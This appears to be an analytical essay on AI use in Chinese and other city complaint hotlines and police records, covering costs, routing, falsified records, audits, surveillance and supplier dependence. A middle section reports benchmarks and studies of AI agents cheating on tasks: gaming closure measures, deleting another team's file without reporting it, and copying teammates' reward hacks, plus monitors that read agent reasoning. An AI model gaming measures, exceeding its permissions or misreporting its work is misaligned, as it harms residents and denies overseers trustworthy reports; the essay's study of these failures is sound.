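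Suppose a model reads all 25.8 million Beijing requests for one cent each, or $258,000 in total, and refers 1% of them to staff. If each referral takes half an hour of staff time at $20 an hour, the staff cost $2.58 million. A free model would cut the total bill by only 9%.

The city can reduce that larger cost only by referring fewer cases or by dealing with each one faster. In Zhuhai, in southern China, residents of one block smelled something acrid at night, and visits from the property manager and the gas company had not helped. Software sent a resident's hotline call to the right neighbourhood office within seconds. Volunteers then kept watch at night, floor by floor, until they traced the smell to fumes from an old water heater. The problem took two months to fix, according to the reporter 潘 (2026) in *用数字温度守护民生 广东全面启动深化12345热线平台“即接即办”改革*.

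AI that can read material with little human labour matters more where nobody was reading it before. In Tallahassee, analysts already check plate-reader alerts by hand, and a model could take over some of that work by discarding alerts where the photograph shows a different plate. It could not easily tell that police had already recovered a car if nobody had updated the list of wanted vehicles.

### Records that do not match

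Guangdong, the province that includes Zhuhai, did a lot of manual work before it could rely on software to route complaints. Officials listed 4,691 kinds of request, gave each a standard name and code, and stated who was responsible for it. A model's choice can be judged right or wrong only against such a list. A provincial official cited in *魏文涛：用AI推动热线治理从“经验治理”向“智慧治理”转型* (肖, 2026) says the province has since put standard labels on more than 100 million work orders.

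In Shenzhen, new operators once had to learn more than 4,000 categories, and misrouted complaints were common. The supplier, China Telecom, says its system now sends over 95% to the right department. That is probably an improvement, although the company gives no figure for the human operators. Guangdong handles more than 65 million requests a year, so a 5% error rate across the province would still misroute over 3 million.

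Merging two departments' databases is also harder than choosing a category for one complaint. One bureau might record the water in an underpass as centimetres above the road, and another as metres above sea level. A model can convert between them if a document explains both scales. Otherwise it may guess, and the map will show the guess as if it were a measurement.

A fair test would use records that staff had already matched by hand, and would count both the pairs the model missed and those it joined by mistake. Wrong matches can matter more, because in a system like Xinjiang's they could lead to detention. A model that links a million records to people with 98% accuracy would attach 20,000 of them to the wrong person.

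Better software also cannot make one department act for another. Jiangsu province's hotline received 44 million requests in 2025, and its managers concluded that the underlying problem was how powers were divided between departments. The province passed a regulation that sets out each body's duties and lets departments station staff at the hotline. Nanjing's police had already done this with ten officers. 央视网's *12345，拨通后的变革* (2026) reports that requests for help that used to have a deadline of five working days now get an answer in about ten minutes. The deadline was a maximum rather than an average, so the gain is smaller than it looks, but much of it came from stationing the officers at the hotline.

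### False records and the means to check them

Many cities accept a photograph as proof that a crew has finished a job, but a crew can now generate one with AI. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, American adults correctly spotted about 71% of images from early versions of the generator Midjourney. For images from models that came out in 2025 or later, their success rate fell to 54%, barely better than the 50% they would get by guessing.

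Written records have the same weakness. An officer who wants to record a burglary as a theft can now ask a model for a fluent description that fits the lesser offence, which would get past the kind of audit suggested for Washington.

Models also greatly reduce the work of checking reports. Suppose police give a model 30,000 reports, 1,500 of which understate the offence. If the model catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 3% of the rest, it flags 2,205 reports, of which 1,350 (61%) need correcting. At ten minutes each, a reviewer would finish in under 370 hours. Most of the flags would be correct because downgraded reports would be far more common in the files than wanted people are in a crowd.

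But commanders may have the same model as the auditors and could revise a description until it passed. The check would then have to use evidence the officer did not write, such as the recording of the emergency call. A model could compare every call with its report, as Washington's inspectors wanted. The police department refused to make that comparison, but not because of cost.

Zhuhai shows how this can work. When a resident complains about any of 76 kinds of problem, such as illegal parking or unauthorised building, the hotline sends a drone over the site, and again after the department reports the job done. Faking the pictures is much harder because the department being judged does not take them. A drone can check only what is visible from above, so it would not have helped with the fumes.

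Automation can also change an indicator when nobody lies. Shenzhen's software merges repeated complaints about the same problem and has cut the number of duplicates by 89%. Suppose an office fixes nine problems that drew one call each and fails to fix a tenth that drew 100. Its resolution rate is 8% if the city counts calls (9 of 109) and 90% if it counts problems (9 of 10). Either count is defensible, but a city that switches from counting calls to counting problems would see a large improvement on its dashboard.

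So AI could raise or lower g, the ease of falsifying. Falsifying probably gets harder where someone outside the department holds a second record, and easier where the department's own photographs and text are the only evidence.

### Agents that cheat on their tasks

Some cities will want AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, to handle complaints from start to finish. An agent scored on how many cases it closes can have the same problem as a drainage crew with a 90% target.

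In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* published how often AI agents cheated on ordinary tasks. Across 20 models, the share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model faced 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a file another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

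A hotline agent could do something similar by merging an open complaint into a closed one, or by marking a road as dry because a dead sensor reads zero. In both settings, the agent receives a routine instruction and can find a shortcut that satisfies the measure. The test differs from city work in that a hotline agent cannot mend a pipe and depends on what crews and residents tell it, and it may face fewer shortcuts, or more. The rates are also imprecise because there are only 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%.

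The 0.8% rate therefore gives only a sense of scale, not a forecast for a city. An agent that falsely closed 0.8% of Beijing's requests would falsely close about 560 a day, and one that falsely closed half of them would make the closure figures worthless. Districts using different models might also have very different rates of false closure, which would make any ranking of them unreliable.

Cheating can spread from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on more than 20,000 agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated without any teammates' work to copy. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did. Rejecting the cheat offered little protection, since 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer rejected one. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with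 a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

City agents would often work from a shared record of past cases, so they could copy a false closure when handling later cases. Removing it from the record might matter more than marking it as wrong. Unannounced inspections, as suggested for Beijing's hotline, would also help, because agents could not predict which closures a person would check.

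Managers can monitor an AI agent more closely than an employee. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, uses a model to read the full record of an agent's reasoning and actions and look for cheating. No police force has a comparable record of what a commander was thinking when reclassifying a burglary as a theft. The monitor may still miss some cases, so the institute treats its results as lower bounds.

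### New questions for old data

In San Diego, incompatible software slowed new uses of old data. In Hangzhou, new uses were slow because departments could not specify what they wanted. A general-purpose AI model weakens both barriers. An official can ask it in plain words which callers mentioned a certain bank, without anyone having to buy software, write a specification or go to the council.

The model will also answer a vague question. If officials asked for social credit scores without saying how to calculate them, it would produce them anyway, and the officials might not notice that it had invented the method.

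Besides taking calls, Shenzhen's hotline system already monitors 461 accounts and 42 online platforms for 1,152 keywords. It opens a case when a post gives an accurate address and a picture, so the city may repair a broken railing before anybody complains. With different keywords, the same system could look for people planning a protest.

Some plans combine help and monitoring from the start. Shenzhen's industry bureau (深圳市工业和信息化局) has published *城市+AI”应用场景清单（第五批）*, a list of AI tools that departments want. The first would offer free legal guidance to about 500,000 people involved in labour disputes, and would also help officials monitor cases for risk and control "key" ones. This would not be function creep, because the list states both purposes, but a worker who asks the assistant about unpaid wages may still not expect the question to inform a risk score.

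The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) encourage officials to use AI to make surveillance more effective, according to the American translators' summary. But the guidelines also require departments to define how they use models and within what limits, China Daily (2025) reports.

Models could strengthen audits of police searches. San Diego's quarterly audits can cover as few as ten plate queries, but a model could read every logged query and flag those whose stated reason does not match a case file. Questions in plain language are also easier to audit than a plate number and a case code. The audit fails if officers enter false reasons that match real cases, or if the people who read the results report to the police chief.

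### Dependence on the model's supplier

China Telecom has supplied 28 AI applications to Guangdong's hotlines, and 20 of the province's cities use its tools. A city with a general model might need fewer specialised programs from separate suppliers, but more of its work would then pass through one company.

Open-weight models are the usual answer to dependence on a supplier. Anyone can download and run them on their own machines, so a supplier cannot withdraw a model as Cisco withdrew the platform that five Karnataka cities had chosen. Several companies can also compete to host the same model. Open models are often good enough. The best ones that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

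The four open-weight models in Gray Swan's test cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, far more than the best closed models. That may not matter much for sorting complaints, where an operator sees each suggestion, but it matters a great deal for an agent that closes cases alone.

A city also needs computers and staff to run a model. In March 2025 Thome described shortages of computing power and energy in many parts of China as a bottleneck. China's guidelines tell counties to reuse the models and computing power of higher levels of government. This saves money and avoids dozens of small contracts, but it makes counties dependent on the province instead of on suppliers. It may also let the province see what counties ask the models.

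Even as prices fall, a city that leaves an old system must still rebuild the links to cameras and departments' databases. Replacing the model can be fairly easy if the city knows how to compare candidates. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) presents a set of tests, built for the City of Amsterdam and other Dutch public bodies, that rates more than 30 models on quality, bias and efficiency in Dutch. Officials who kept a few hundred of their own past cases for such tests could try a rival model before negotiating a renewal. Staff would still need to rewrite any instructions they had tuned to the old model.

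### Three forecasts

One forecast is that AI will make monitoring effective for the first time. On this view, cities failed mainly because they had too few people to watch hundreds of cameras or read millions of complaints, and that problem is now nearly solved. The forecast covers harmful uses as well as good ones. American translators of *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age*, by the Chinese state think tank CAICT, noted that many local governments focused on detecting and suppressing social disturbances early. The best evidence for the forecast would be improvement in measures the centre cannot manipulate, such as flood deaths in comparable storms, victim surveys or satellite readings. The improvement should also be larger where the equipment worked but staff had been short.

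Sceptics expect bad inputs and bad incentives to persist on a larger scale. A model cannot get data from a broken sensor, and it does not change what officials' appraisals reward. Staff would also have to correct the models' work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including two of the strongest, on its own staff's tasks, and none met its standard for an employee. The sceptics' forecast would gain support if cities' reported results kept improving after they adopted AI while independently measured results did not.

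The two forecasts could be tested on the same hotline. Suppose a city reports that its resolution rate rose from 90% to 97% after it introduced a model, and unannounced inspections before the change had found a true rate of 80%. If inspectors now find 90%, the service has improved and the gap between the reported and inspected rates has shrunk from ten points to seven. If they still find 80%, the gap has grown to 17 points and the model has mainly improved the paper records. Guangdong's cities could provide a comparison group if they introduced the tools at different times.

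Optimists expect better monitoring to improve services and expose corrupt officials. Zhuhai's drone checks and Jiayuguan's faster forms give some support to the claim about services, and Guangdong's officials openly name false closure of cases as a problem they want to fix. There is much less evidence that better monitoring would expose corruption. In the prefecture that Pan and Chen studied, officials held back complaints about themselves. A provincial model that read every complaint directly could bypass such officials, but only if the province wanted to know and residents still dared to complain.

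Corruption cases against a few minor officials would be weak evidence, because governments already punished such officials before AI. Stronger evidence would be that officials with powerful friends were investigated as often as others facing similar complaints. Guangdong already labels complaints by subject and by the body responsible, so it could publish how many accused an official of wrongdoing and what happened next.
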